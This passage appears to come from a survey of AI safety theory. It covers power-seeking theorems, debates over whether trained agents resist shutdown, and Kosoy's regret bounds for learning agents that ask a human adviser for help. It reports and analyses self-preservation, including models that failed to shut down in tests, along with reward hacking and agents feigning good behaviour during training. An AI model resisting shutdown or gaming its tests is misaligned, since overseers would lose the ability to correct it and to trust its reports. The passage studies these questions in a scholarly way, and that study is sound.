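Turner and colleagues call such symmetries hard to satisfy, so they also prove a version for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. This version ignores the agent's route and compares only the places or loops where it can end up. It covers the robot's choice as I first described it and Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. A player who turns left into a ghost reaches one final screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Not turning left is therefore optimal for most reward functions, though most of these have nothing to do with the game's real score.

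Optimal policies don't have to seek power. In one of the paper's small environments, one move leads to a state with power ¾ and another to a state with power ⅔, yet with random rewards the second move is optimal two thirds of the time. The first move keeps more end states within reach, but it is a detour for most goals. The model also contains no other people. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand whether, or when, an agent that seeks power in their sense tends to take it from others.

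### Dropping optimality

Trained policies are rarely optimal, so the 2021 results, which assume optimality, do not apply directly to them. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the argument also works for non-optimal decision procedures, as long as changing the goal can redirect them. They call this property retargetability.

In their setting, a procedure chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B, and has an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable n times over from A to B if there are n ways of shuffling the parameter that meet three conditions:

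- each shuffle turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B,
- the result is still a parameter that the procedure could have,
- no two of the results are the same.

Every parameter that favours A then comes with n others that favour B, so in each orbit at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A, and at least n/(n + 1) of them make B at least as likely as A. This also settled a question from the earlier paper, which had proved only that "most" means at least half and had conjectured that 500 times as many options would mean 500 times as many reward functions favouring them.

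Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. The outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man ends up with a fruit for each utility of being killed by the ghost. Each column covers two of the six orders.

| How Pac-Man chooses | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 |
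|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Takes the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational: favours better outcomes, with some randomness | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Satisficer: picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first three procedures favour survival in four orders out of six. The satisficer favours it in two orders and is evenly split in the other four, so it never favours the ghost. The general theorem covers all of these, quantilizers (which pick at random from some top fraction of the options), and any other procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of its options. For most goals, satisficers and quantilizers still lean towards the larger set of outcomes, although researchers had hoped they would be safer than maximisers because they don't optimise as hard.

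The second row shows that the result depends little on intelligence. An agent that always takes the worst outcome avoids the ghost just as often as one that takes the best. The theorem holds because Pac-Man has more outcomes to choose from while he is alive, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that clever agents will protect themselves because survival helps them reach their goals. The theorem does assume that the agent can bring about the outcome it picks. As Turner and Tadepalli note, turning a steering wheel at random is very different from driving to a randomly chosen destination, and a Pac-Man who moved at random would soon die.

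A procedure that always makes the same choice is not retargetable, because it ignores its parameter. Turner has suggested that a system trained to imitate people is much harder to steer towards extreme outcomes, because it is biased towards what people already do.

### Montezuma's Revenge

To get closer to trained agents, Turner and Tadepalli analysed the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player starts at the top of a ladder and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. They considered a simple learner that tries out the actions and then picks the one with the best estimated reward. They proved that, when rewards are assigned to actions, this learner can be retargeted from "down" to any of the other four actions. As a result, for at least four fifths of the ways to shuffle the rewards among the actions, the learner is at least as likely to choose another action as to go down.

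Suppose that every action except climbing down were fatal. A learner rewarded for actions would still tend to choose a fatal one, since there are four. An agent rewarded for final outcomes would tend to climb down, because it can reach far more outcomes alive. The prediction therefore depends heavily on whether the agent's goals concern actions or final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying but also less useful.

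The example for outcomes is an agent that cares only about the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so for most reward functions the best plan involves leaving the room. The example for reinforcement learning gives a fixed reward for each item the agent holds at the end. If the trained agent stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, swapping the two rewards should send it out for the sword. This works only if the training method can find the sword. DQN, a method from 2015, never learned to leave the first room whatever the rewards, so it was not retargetable in this sense, but a later method, Go-Explore, explores well enough to be retargetable.

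From this, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train an agent for any task they choose. If so, present agents may seem harmless only because they can't yet learn the long sequences of actions needed to gain power. The theorem is rigorous, but its application to learning algorithms in the game is only partly formal. The extension to advanced AI is, as they say, speculation, and it also assumes that different reward functions would train different internal goals into the agent.

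### Trained agents in new situations

Shuffling all possible reward functions ignores that training rules many of them out. An agent that spent its training fetching packages probably didn't learn to want packages destroyed. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. When agents were trained on the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" belong to the set. When Langosco and others moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

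Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a state that it never saw in training, where one action shuts it down and the others don't. Rewards for unseen states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so shuffling them always gives another training-compatible goal. Their proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a *recurrent state*, one that the agent can keep returning to:

1. Suppose that shutting down is optimal. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once, and it could have collected the reward for the recurrent state repeatedly.
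2. The reward for shutdown must therefore be the larger of the two.
3. After the swap, the larger reward belongs to the recurrent state, where the agent can collect it repeatedly, so shutting down is no longer optimal.

If there are n suitable recurrent states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, at least 90% do.

A recurrent state is suitable if its discounted number of visits is greater than 1. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to reach a room and can then stay there. The room's discounted number of visits is γ⁹/(1 − γ), which is about 0.67 when γ is 0.8 and about 3.9 when γ is 0.9. A more patient agent has more suitable states, so a larger share of its possible goals favours staying on.

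The result rests on several simplifying assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list and hope that others will relax:

- the agent learns a goal during training,
- it picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set, with every goal equally likely,
- there are finitely many states and actions,
- no reward is negative,
- the discount factor is high,
- the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it saw in training.

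The assumption about negative rewards matters because an agent that is penalized for every further step has a reason to stop. For example, if shutdown has a reward of −0.5 and the recurrent state −1, shutting down is better. It is still better after the two rewards are swapped, because the agent would lose 1 once by shutting down but 0.5 repeatedly in the recurrent state.

The most important assumption is that the goal is chosen at random. An agent that learned in training to do what its operators ask might well keep doing so in an unfamiliar situation, but the theorem gives that goal no more weight than any of its shuffled versions. The next section covers the dispute over whether real training leaves the goal this open, along with Turner's own later doubts and the objections in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

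### Environments outside the theorems' reach

Readers also questioned how many environments satisfy the conditions of the 2021 theorems. One of them, who debated the paper with Turner at length, complained that a reader needs about 20 formal definitions to find out what it proves, and proposed a counterexample that resembles a car on a one-way street. The street has five positions. At the first four, the car can stay or move forward, and the last one amounts to shutdown. For a very patient car with random rewards, the figures are as follows:

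| Position | Power | Share of goals for which moving forward is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1/2 |
| 5 (shutdown) | 0.50 | – |

Moving forward always reduces the car's power, since it can't go back, but at the first three positions most goals favour doing so. Turner replied that the theorem about where agents end up still holds, because only one goal in five takes the car all the way to the last position. He said the claim about individual actions requires a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of final outcomes. On the street, a car that stays put can still reach everything ahead of it, so the sets overlap. He agreed that the paper should have explained this more clearly, and the current version describes such forks and suggests that they are fairly common where actions are irreversible. The choice between staying alive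 and dying always meets this condition, since a dead agent can't reach any other outcome.

The need for a fork also makes the theorems hard to apply to reversible actions. If the agent can undo a step, it can still reach everything it could reach before, so there are no separate futures to compare. Turner and colleagues prove that two states that lead directly to each other have almost the same power for a patient agent. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

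Loops can also keep the theorem from applying. An agent that circles through three rooms spends a third of its time in each, and no relabelling can turn this into staying in one room or alternating between two. So if only the less powerful action leads to a three-room loop, the options after the other action don't contain a copy of that loop.

The paper states that its theorems apply to random environments as well as predictable ones, which is true when their conditions hold. The critic's most serious objection was that randomness usually violates those conditions. If one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random, a player who survives can't be certain of reaching any particular final screen, while one who dies immediately can. The options after surviving then don't contain an exact copy of the option of dying.

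In an extreme case, the conclusion itself can fail. Suppose that dying leads to one end state, while surviving leads to one of two others, decided by a coin toss that the agent can't influence. The three end states have rewards of 10, 9 and 0. The agent prefers dying if it is worth 10, since surviving is then worth 4.5 on average, or if it is worth 9, since surviving is then worth 5 on average. It prefers surviving only if dying is worth 0. Dying is the better choice in four of the six ways to assign the rewards to the end states.

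Turner has argued that the symmetries don't need to hold exactly, and that a little irregular randomness wouldn't stop agents from tending to stay alive. This is plausible when the agent keeps plenty of control over what happens, unlike the agent with the coin toss. But it is an intuition about environments that the theorems don't cover, and the 2021 paper lists irregular randomness and partly hidden states as future work.

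*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that Bostrom's thesis, which the theorems were meant to formalise, covers a wide range of goals and situations, so results that rely on substantial assumptions about either can give it only limited support. The critic thought that nobody should cite the 2021 paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. Turner agreed, but thought the paper already contained enough warnings, including a statement that its results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

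Krakovna and Kramar's theorem avoids some of these problems. Its proof swaps the rewards of only two states at a time, so one part of the environment doesn't have to mirror another. The proof also uses loops, since a recurrent state is one the agent can return to. The theorem allows some randomness, as long as the agent can be certain of reaching the recurrent state and returning to it, but it needs stronger assumptions about the agent and its rewards.

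## Do the power-seeking theorems describe trained systems?

Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions of their 2021 paper to generalise from optimal policies to learned ones, and noted that reinforcement learning researchers are trying to make learned policies closer to optimal. Turner has since come to doubt that optimal policies were the right thing to study, largely because of an argument with Richard Ngo, whose main point he at first rejected.

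### The exchange between Ngo and Turner

Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong incentives to seek power. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. If developers trained a highly intelligent planner with no goals on a random reward function, it would probably learn to seek power. If they trained a randomly initialised neural network on such a function, it would probably get stuck in some mediocre behaviour and never form anything worth calling a goal. Because developers also choose the rewards during training, they might end up with intelligent agents that lack the traits needed for large-scale ambition.

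Ngo also thought it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The optimal policy for a human being would be the best arrangement of neurons for having descendants, and a person with it would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. This is no guide to how actual people behave. Conversely, Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft, but he could say with confidence that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would not take over the world.

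Turner answered that people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. He admitted that the proofs he meant cover only tabular algorithms, which keep a separate entry for every state, and that nobody uses those for serious tasks. The table would be too large, since even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels can take 2⁴⁰⁰ forms, more than the 10¹²⁰ lines of play that Shannon estimated for chess. Ngo added that almost none of the interesting proofs hold for neural networks, and that people who have to choose will prefer an unproved algorithm that works to a proved one that doesn't.

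Turner then compared his theory to the physicist's spherical cow. He argued that a theorist who starts with a sphere and then asks which differences from real cows matter is better off than one who refuses to think about spheres. Ngo thought a model isn't useful just because it is simple. Some simplified theories, such as behaviourism in psychology, left the people who studied them with a worse understanding of the subject, and he wanted an argument that Turner's model was not one of these.

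His more serious charge was that optimal policies and learned skill are different phenomena. Turner's cow, he said, had infinite weight, so the model predicted that the cow would swallow the hill. An optimal policy for a table of states is a list of the best action in each state, which looks like skill only in very simple cases. He compared it to the philosopher Ned Block's Blockhead, an imaginary machine that converses by looking up a prepared reply to anything a person could say.

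Turner's best reply was that theory can rule out some behaviour without predicting exactly what an agent will do. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was sure that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that most goals are better served by avoiding shutdown, a superintelligent agent can see it too, whether or not its policy is optimal. The argument requires only a competent agent, so it answers Ngo's complaint that optimal behaviour takes infinite computing power. But it assumes that the agent has a goal and compares plans by how well they serve it.

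Ngo closed by questioning that assumption. He argued that power-seeking matters mainly after training, when an agent pursues goals it has learned, and those goals may look nothing like a random sample of reward functions. Neural networks might be very good at learning rules of conduct and very bad at learning to plan for outcomes, in which case agents trained on almost any reward function would do well without seeking power. Turner agreed that this was important, but he remained highly sceptical that the idealised theory made people's reasoning worse.

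He later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies, and that not listening had been "a serious error" that made his own work much less useful. He kept one claim, that the theorems are informative about a planning agent's internal utility functions, defined over its own picture of the world.

Ngo and colleagues argue that many goals give an agent reasons to seek power, and that training could reinforce such goals. An agent that expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour will behave well during training and earn high reward, which strengthens its goals. This argument is about learned goals and does not depend on any claim about optimal policies.

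### Reward functions and goals

In September 2021, Turner told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to get the properties people want from advanced AI, drawing on his own power-seeking paper. A maximiser considers all the outcomes it could bring about and uses a rule to find the best one, and the theorems describe what tends to follow from that.

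Alex Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, raised the further question of whether training produces reward maximisers at all. The 2021 theorems count reward functions for which a certain action is optimal. Applying them to a trained network requires assuming that training on a reward function yields a nearly optimal policy for it, so that the reward function can stand in for the network's goal.

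Turner uses drugs to illustrate the problem. Value iteration, an algorithm that provably finds optimal policies, repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world carries a huge reward, its value eventually reaches the agent's present location, and the best policy is to go and take it. But a real agent that had to try every action to learn this would soon kill itself. The conditions of the convergence theorems therefore don't hold for real agents, and people can decide to avoid drugs whose effects they understand.

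In his alternative picture, a human presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognising and grabbing rubbish. When the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it can also see that retraining itself to care about the button would leave the rubbish uncleared.

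That last step is a case of instrumental convergence, since keeping its current goals helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Turner's argument against his earlier paper thus relies on the thesis that the paper was meant to formalise. His colleague Quintin Pope added that the robot might still seek control of the button to stop people from changing its values, which would be a familiar kind of power-seeking.

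Turner now holds that the 2021 paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal. He says he has since added disclaimers and considers the updated version passable. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli warn that they use "reward function" loosely, and that training an agent on a reward function doesn't ensure that it will keep optimising that function in new situations.

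Turner thinks the 2022 paper has a real chance of applying to realistic training. It treats retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. The theorem requires only that changing the reward function changes what the trained policy does, so it can apply even if the policy doesn't adopt the reward function as its goal. He still hesitated to publicise the result, because he thought the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided. He defends it as a description of the default incentives of decision-makers that "care about things", such as those that choose plans by how many diamonds the plans produce.

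One reader pointed out a limit of the theorems that also applies to the 2022 version. Suppose an agent plays a game of up to a million steps and can stop at any time, and each possible reward function rewards stopping at one particular step. At the first step, continuing is optimal under all but one of the million reward functions. But a developer who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can reward it for stopping there. The theorem describes a collection of agents with different rewards, and developers don't choose rewards at random.

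### Does resisting shutdown amount to seizing control?

Philosophers have objected to a different step, from the theorems to human extinction or disempowerment. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes an argument from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The argument's central claims are that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, and that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans until humanity has permanently lost control.

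Thorstad argues that this requires a very strong form of instrumental convergence, in which agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. It is not enough that power is useful for most goals, or even that most agents will seek some of it. Money, for example, would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

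Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems support a different premise. He reads them as showing that an agent bent on disempowering humanity would resist shutdown. That helps to answer people who say we could just switch it off, but it doesn't explain why an agent would want to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will accumulate resources at others' expense, but Thorstad points out that they offer no extended argument for this. In their sense of "power", an agent gains power by getting into a better position to achieve its goals, which could be to save the whales or drink green tea.

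The objection is right about the gap, but the theorems cover more than Thorstad's reading allows. They apply to most goals, including harmless ones, so they don't presuppose an agent that already wants to disempower people. If an agent with a slightly wrong goal resists shutdown, its developers can no longer correct the goal, which is a problem even if the agent never planned to take control. The theorems don't show that the agent would go to catastrophic lengths, because they only compare which options are better and don't account for the agent's scruples or the harm its resistance would do.

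### Redrawing the model

Thorstad's second objection is that a designer could change the environment so that the result no longer holds. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave, each corresponding to something harmless such as counting sheep.

The robot in the previous section could reach a workshop, a library or shutdown, and it preferred shutdown for a third of the ways to order the rewards. If we replace shutdown with five sheep-counting Dreamland states, there are seven end states. The highest reward falls on a Dreamland state in 5/7 of the orders, so about 71% of goals favour Dreamland. With d Dreamland states and r rooms, the share is d/(r + d), so a modeller can bring it as close to 100% as desired by adding Dreamland states.

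Thorstad considers two replies and sees a problem with each. A defender of the theorems could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or the defender could say that any sophisticated agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad finds this plausible, but says the defender would then be abandoning the counting argument, because the same reasoning makes it irrelevant that shutdown is only one state.

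A defender can avoid part of this dilemma by counting something other than states. If the robot's goals depend only on whether it ends up with sheep, tools or books, Dreamland counts as one outcome and the share falls back to a third. But the defender then has to justify this description with evidence about what trained agents distinguish and care about. The informal argument doesn't have this problem, because it concerns what an agent can do for its goal while running and doesn't count end states. Dreamland therefore weakens the percentages in the theorems more than the idea behind them.

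### Which goals training produces

The third objection concerns shuffled goals. Thorstad supposes that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who enjoys robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Suppose he also values blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. A crime now has the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways to arrange the four numbers, but he is no more likely to commit one.

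An agent's upbringing or training determines its values, and the 2021 model includes no training. Thorstad expects that a highly intelligent agent, trained on reasonably good data, would learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even if most shuffles of its values favour something else. This is his strongest objection, and it agrees with what Ngo told Turner about learned goals.

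His evidence that training will instil decent values is weaker. He cites the moral understanding of language models, and reports that GPT-4o, when asked to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to give every living person tumours for research. A good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a system does during a long task. Carlsmith had also considered a version of this objection, that training systems not to seek power may not be very hard if people actively try to, since evolution wasn't trying. He still expected systems that plan towards problematic objectives to have incentives to seek power by default.

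Thorstad thinks many of his remarks also apply to later theorems, but Krakovna and Kramar partly answer the third. They count only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training, so their shuffles affect only unseen states, where the training data don't determine what the agent wants. In Thorstad's example, a good upbringing determines how he treats old ladies, and the theorem is about situations his upbringing didn't cover.

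What remains is their assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. We can work out how much that matters. Their proof pairs each goal that favours shutdown with n different goals that favour staying on. If training makes the shutdown goal at most w times as likely as each of its partners, the share of agents that avoid shutdown is still at least

n/(n + w)

With nine suitable states, the guarantee is 90% when w is 1, but 50% when w is 9 and 10% when w is 81. A mild preference for obedient goals therefore lowers the guarantee only slightly, while a strong one removes most of it. Unlike n, which the theorem gives, w can only be found by experiment.

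Readers have also argued over n. One pointed out that n depends on having many recurrent states and only one shutdown state, so adding shutdown states would weaken the result, much as in Dreamland. The same reader thought the proof might fail if a neural network of fixed size has to represent the goal, because the number of goals it can learn need not grow with the number of states. Another replied that the proof requires only some situations that the agent never met in training, and there are always plenty of those. Both may be right. Unseen situations certainly exist, but a network probably extends its goal to them systematically, while the theorem treats the extension as random.

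### How strong is the bias?

In *Instrumental divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how human override affects an AI's incentives, reports his conclusion that random desires only bias an agent towards certain choices and don't guarantee them. He finds one bias towards preserving one's desires and another towards choices that leave more choices for later.

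Such a bias can be strong, as it was for the robot with 99 rooms, or negligible. If one action leads to 10 outcomes and another to 11, and all outcomes are equally likely to be the agent's favourite, about 52% of random agents (11 out of 21) take the second action. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know how strong the bias is in its situation.

According to Thorstad, Gallow also doubts that disempowering people would preserve an agent's options, since a world with fewer people may offer fewer choices. An agent biased towards keeping its options open also need not try to make them as secure as possible by eliminating everybody who could take them away. Gallow concludes that showing that AI agents will seek power in a troubling sense requires more assumptions about what they are like and what they want.

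*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches a more favourable conclusion with similar tools. It uses randomly drawn utility functions to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, and asks which branches of a decision tree a random agent would probably choose. It concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but that the idea has limited predictive use unless an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. In that case the details of the goal matter less, because almost any goal would be easier to achieve with complete control. No current system is in that position, so the thesis might be most reliable in the cases that worry people most, where nobody can test it safely.

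### What current models can show

In tests by Biyani and colleagues, models sometimes failed to shut down when told to. That fits the theorems, but the models may also have kept working because their training rewarded finishing tasks, or because they were imitating AI characters in the text they learned from. Compliance is equally hard to interpret, because developers train their models to comply. The theorems are about the share of possible goals that favour survival, and a handful of commercial models trained in similar ways do not provide a random sample of those goals.

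The evidence on reward hacking, in which models exploit flaws in how people score them, needs similar care. In 2025, models often wrote the expected test answers into their code instead of solving the problem. Turner's *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* classes this as specification gaming, in which the model finds an unintended way to complete the task, and distinguishes it from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers gradually nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

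Posting on the forum as TurnTrout, he made the same complaint about an OpenAI study of reward hacking. He objected that the study's analogy involved people who already wanted money, whereas an AI doesn't start out wanting reward and is only updated by it. He granted that the model was optimising for something, such as passing the tests.

A commenter on Turner's post thought that OpenAI's o3 model really does "want" to solve its task, in a weak sense, and will sometimes do strange things to solve it that training never rewarded. If so, o3 has something like the inner goal that Turner thinks the theorems can describe, and shutting it down halfway would stop it from finishing the task. But the commenter believed that this motive appears only in certain kinds of coding work. An agent whose goal ends with the task also has little reason to protect itself afterwards, and much less reason to acquire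 resources than the very patient agents in the theorems.

Turner has also become less confident that no model will ever seek reward itself. In 2022 he assumed that an agent would form its goals before it knew anything about reward. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen their existing thoughts about it. He still predicts that standard training won't produce a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task. He has published criteria for proving this prediction wrong, including that the system must choose reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. Such a system would fit part of the 2021 picture, because reward would be its goal. The counting would then be unnecessary, since we could ask directly whether survival serves that goal.

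Researchers could test Krakovna and Kramar's version more directly by training many agents on the same task from different random starting points, putting each one in an unfamiliar situation with an off switch, and counting how many avoid being shut down. A share well below the theorem's n/(n + 1) would mean that training produces some compatible goals more often than others. Langosco's experiment with the moved coin already hints at this, since the agent went for the end of the level when the coin fitted its training equally well. If repeated runs nearly always give that result, training consistently favours certain compatible goals, and researchers would have to learn which ones before they could say how often a trained agent will resist shutdown.

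## Regret bounds and learnability in Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

The agents in the power-seeking theorems already know how their world works, but a real agent has to learn this and can do harm while it learns. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa and a member of the small Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), has built a research programme around that problem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 overview, gives the programme's goal as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She thinks such a theory could let people prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least form strongly supported conjectures about it, though they would still have to check the proof's assumptions. She compares this to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure doesn't help someone who uses their birthday as a password.

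### Regret and learnability

Most of the programme's theorems are regret bounds. Over T steps in an environment e, the regret of a policy π is

regret(π, e, T) = (the most reward any policy can expect in e) − (the reward π can expect in e)

Regret is measured against the best policy for e, so a learner nearly always has some, and the question is how fast it grows with T. A class of environments is *learnable* if we can choose one policy for each T so that the average regret per step tends to zero in every environment in the class as T grows.

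Suppose a gambler has T plays on two slot machines. One pays 0.6 on average and the other 0.5, but the gambler doesn't know which is which. Regret is the total amount the gambler loses, on average, compared with always playing the better machine. Choosing at random adds 0.05 to the regret per play, however long the game lasts. If the gambler instead tries each machine 500 times and then sticks with the one that paid more, the trial adds about 50 in total, which is 0.5% of ten thousand plays and 0.005% of a million. There is a small chance of sticking with the wrong machine, so longer games need longer trials. The best methods for such problems keep regret roughly proportional to √T, which is 1,000 for a million plays. This is written Õ(√T), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out as well as constants.

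### Traps

The gambler can recover from mistakes. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a minimal example where an agent can't. The agent has two actions, a and b. In the first world, it earns 1 at every step as long as it chooses a, but if it ever chooses b, it moves permanently to a state where it earns nothing. In the second world, a and b swap roles.

Before its first step, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. Let p be the probability that its policy starts with a. In the first world, the policy makes the fatal choice with probability 1 − p and loses all T units of reward, so its regret is at least (1 − p)T. In the second world it is at least pT. The two figures add up to T, so one of them must be at least half of that:

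worst-case regret ≥ max((1 − p)T, pT) ≥ T/2

Tossing a coin achieves exactly T/2 and no policy does better, so the two-world class is not learnable. A state like the one that gives no reward is called a trap.

Reinforcement learning theorists usually avoid the problem of traps in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment has none. Others divide time into episodes, and either reset the world after each one or ignore the damage from earlier episodes when they measure regret in the next. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low episodic regret eventually enter every trap they encounter, if they cover a general enough class of environments. That may be acceptable in a video game, but not for a system that steers a spaceship or performs surgery, unless a simulation can reproduce everything that matters about the real task. She also notes that other agents create traps by having memories,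 since nobody can return to the state before an action that someone else remembers.

### Asking for help

Kosoy's solution in 2019 was to let the agent ask for help. At each step it either acts or delegates. When it delegates, an adviser, most naturally a human, chooses the action, and the agent sees both the choice and the result. She assumes that:

- the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-run value,
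- in every state, the adviser takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some fixed number ε.

The second condition is easy to meet. If ε is 0.01, the adviser could spend almost 99 steps in 100 on harmless but useless actions. An agent that always delegated could then do badly, so the agent has to learn to outperform its adviser.

The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing how the world responds to actions and how the adviser behaves. At regular intervals, it picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis until the next pick. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action can't lead into a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. The agent updates its beliefs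 as it goes and drops hypotheses that have become too improbable.

In the two-world example, the agent delegates its first step to the adviser. If the adviser chooses a, the agent learns that a is safe and that it is in the first world, which is all it needs to know, without losing any reward.

Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor γ, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of T. With γ at 0.9999, the agent in effect plans for 10,000 steps. She proved that total regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) and that the number of delegations grows roughly like T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, this gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 requests for help over 10,000 steps, and a regret of 1 million and 100 requests over 100 million steps. Average regret per step falls from 10% to 1%, and the agent asks for help less often.

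The constants are large, however. The worst-case regret bound includes the factor N^1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so average regret can't exceed 1. Even if all the other factors were 1, the bound wouldn't improve on that limit until T passed 10¹² steps.

The theorem makes an otherwise impossible task possible by leaving the hardest part, avoiding irreversible mistakes, to the adviser, who must never make one in any state the agent reaches. People do make such mistakes, and an advanced AI could reach situations nobody has experienced. The theorem also requires the true world and the true adviser to be among the hypotheses the agent considers.

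### When the true world is not on the list

Theorists call this last requirement realizability, and it is rarely realistic. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world would be far too large for any agent inside it to compute with. Other agents make realizability even harder to satisfy, because of the grain-of-truth problem described earlier. Reflective oracles are one possible solution, but Kosoy objects that they work only if all the agents use the same oracle, which amounts to coordinating the agents' designs in advance.

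Low regret in every environment on the list doesn't guarantee good behaviour outside it. A researcher who compared Kosoy's theory with classical learning theory illustrates this with an agent that earns 1 for choosing X and 0 for choosing Y. After each choice it sees a 0 or a 1, which has no effect on its reward. In all its hypotheses, each observation is an independent draw, like a coin toss. The agent chooses Y while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and chooses X forever once the pattern breaks.

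With a fair coin, the pattern has a 50% chance of continuing at each step, so the agent chooses Y only 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times on average. With a biased coin, the average never exceeds 2.2. The agent therefore has very low regret in every environment on its list. But if the observations really do alternate, like day and night, it chooses Y forever and earns nothing.

The researcher admitted that the policy looks contrived, but the usual theorems allow it. A longer list doesn't solve the problem, because the policy can wait for a more complicated pattern. If the list contains every world with finitely many hidden states and no traps, the pattern can be a 1 at each square-free position (one not divisible by any square above 1) and a 0 everywhere else.

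One alternative is *agnostic* learning, which makes no assumption about the environment and requires the learner only to do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that achieving agnostic guarantees takes too much computation even for some simple prediction problems, and usually takes an impractical amount of data in reinforcement learning.

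### Sets of probabilities

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a different approach called infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what the agent will observe after each action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions, and the environment may use any member, including a different one each time. Earlier theorists of imprecise probability called such a set a *credal set* if it was closed and convex (any mixture of two members is also a member).

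The agent judges an action by the worst distribution in its set. If h(a) is the set that hypothesis h gives for action a, then the value of a is

v(a) = the minimum, over distributions P in h(a), of the expected reward under P

and the regret over T rounds, if h is true, is

regret = T × (the maximum of v(a) over all actions) − the expected total reward

Suppose that under the true hypothesis, machine A pays between 0.6 and 0.8 on average and machine B between 0.3 and 1. Machine A has the better worst case, so an agent that earns 0.6 per round has no regret, even if B would have paid 1 in every round.

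This relaxes realizability. The list of hypotheses must still include a true one, but that hypothesis can leave out whatever the agent can't model. In Appel and Kosoy's example of a household robot, ordinary probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, and a set of distributions covers the behaviour of the people around it, which may depend on how the robot has treated them.

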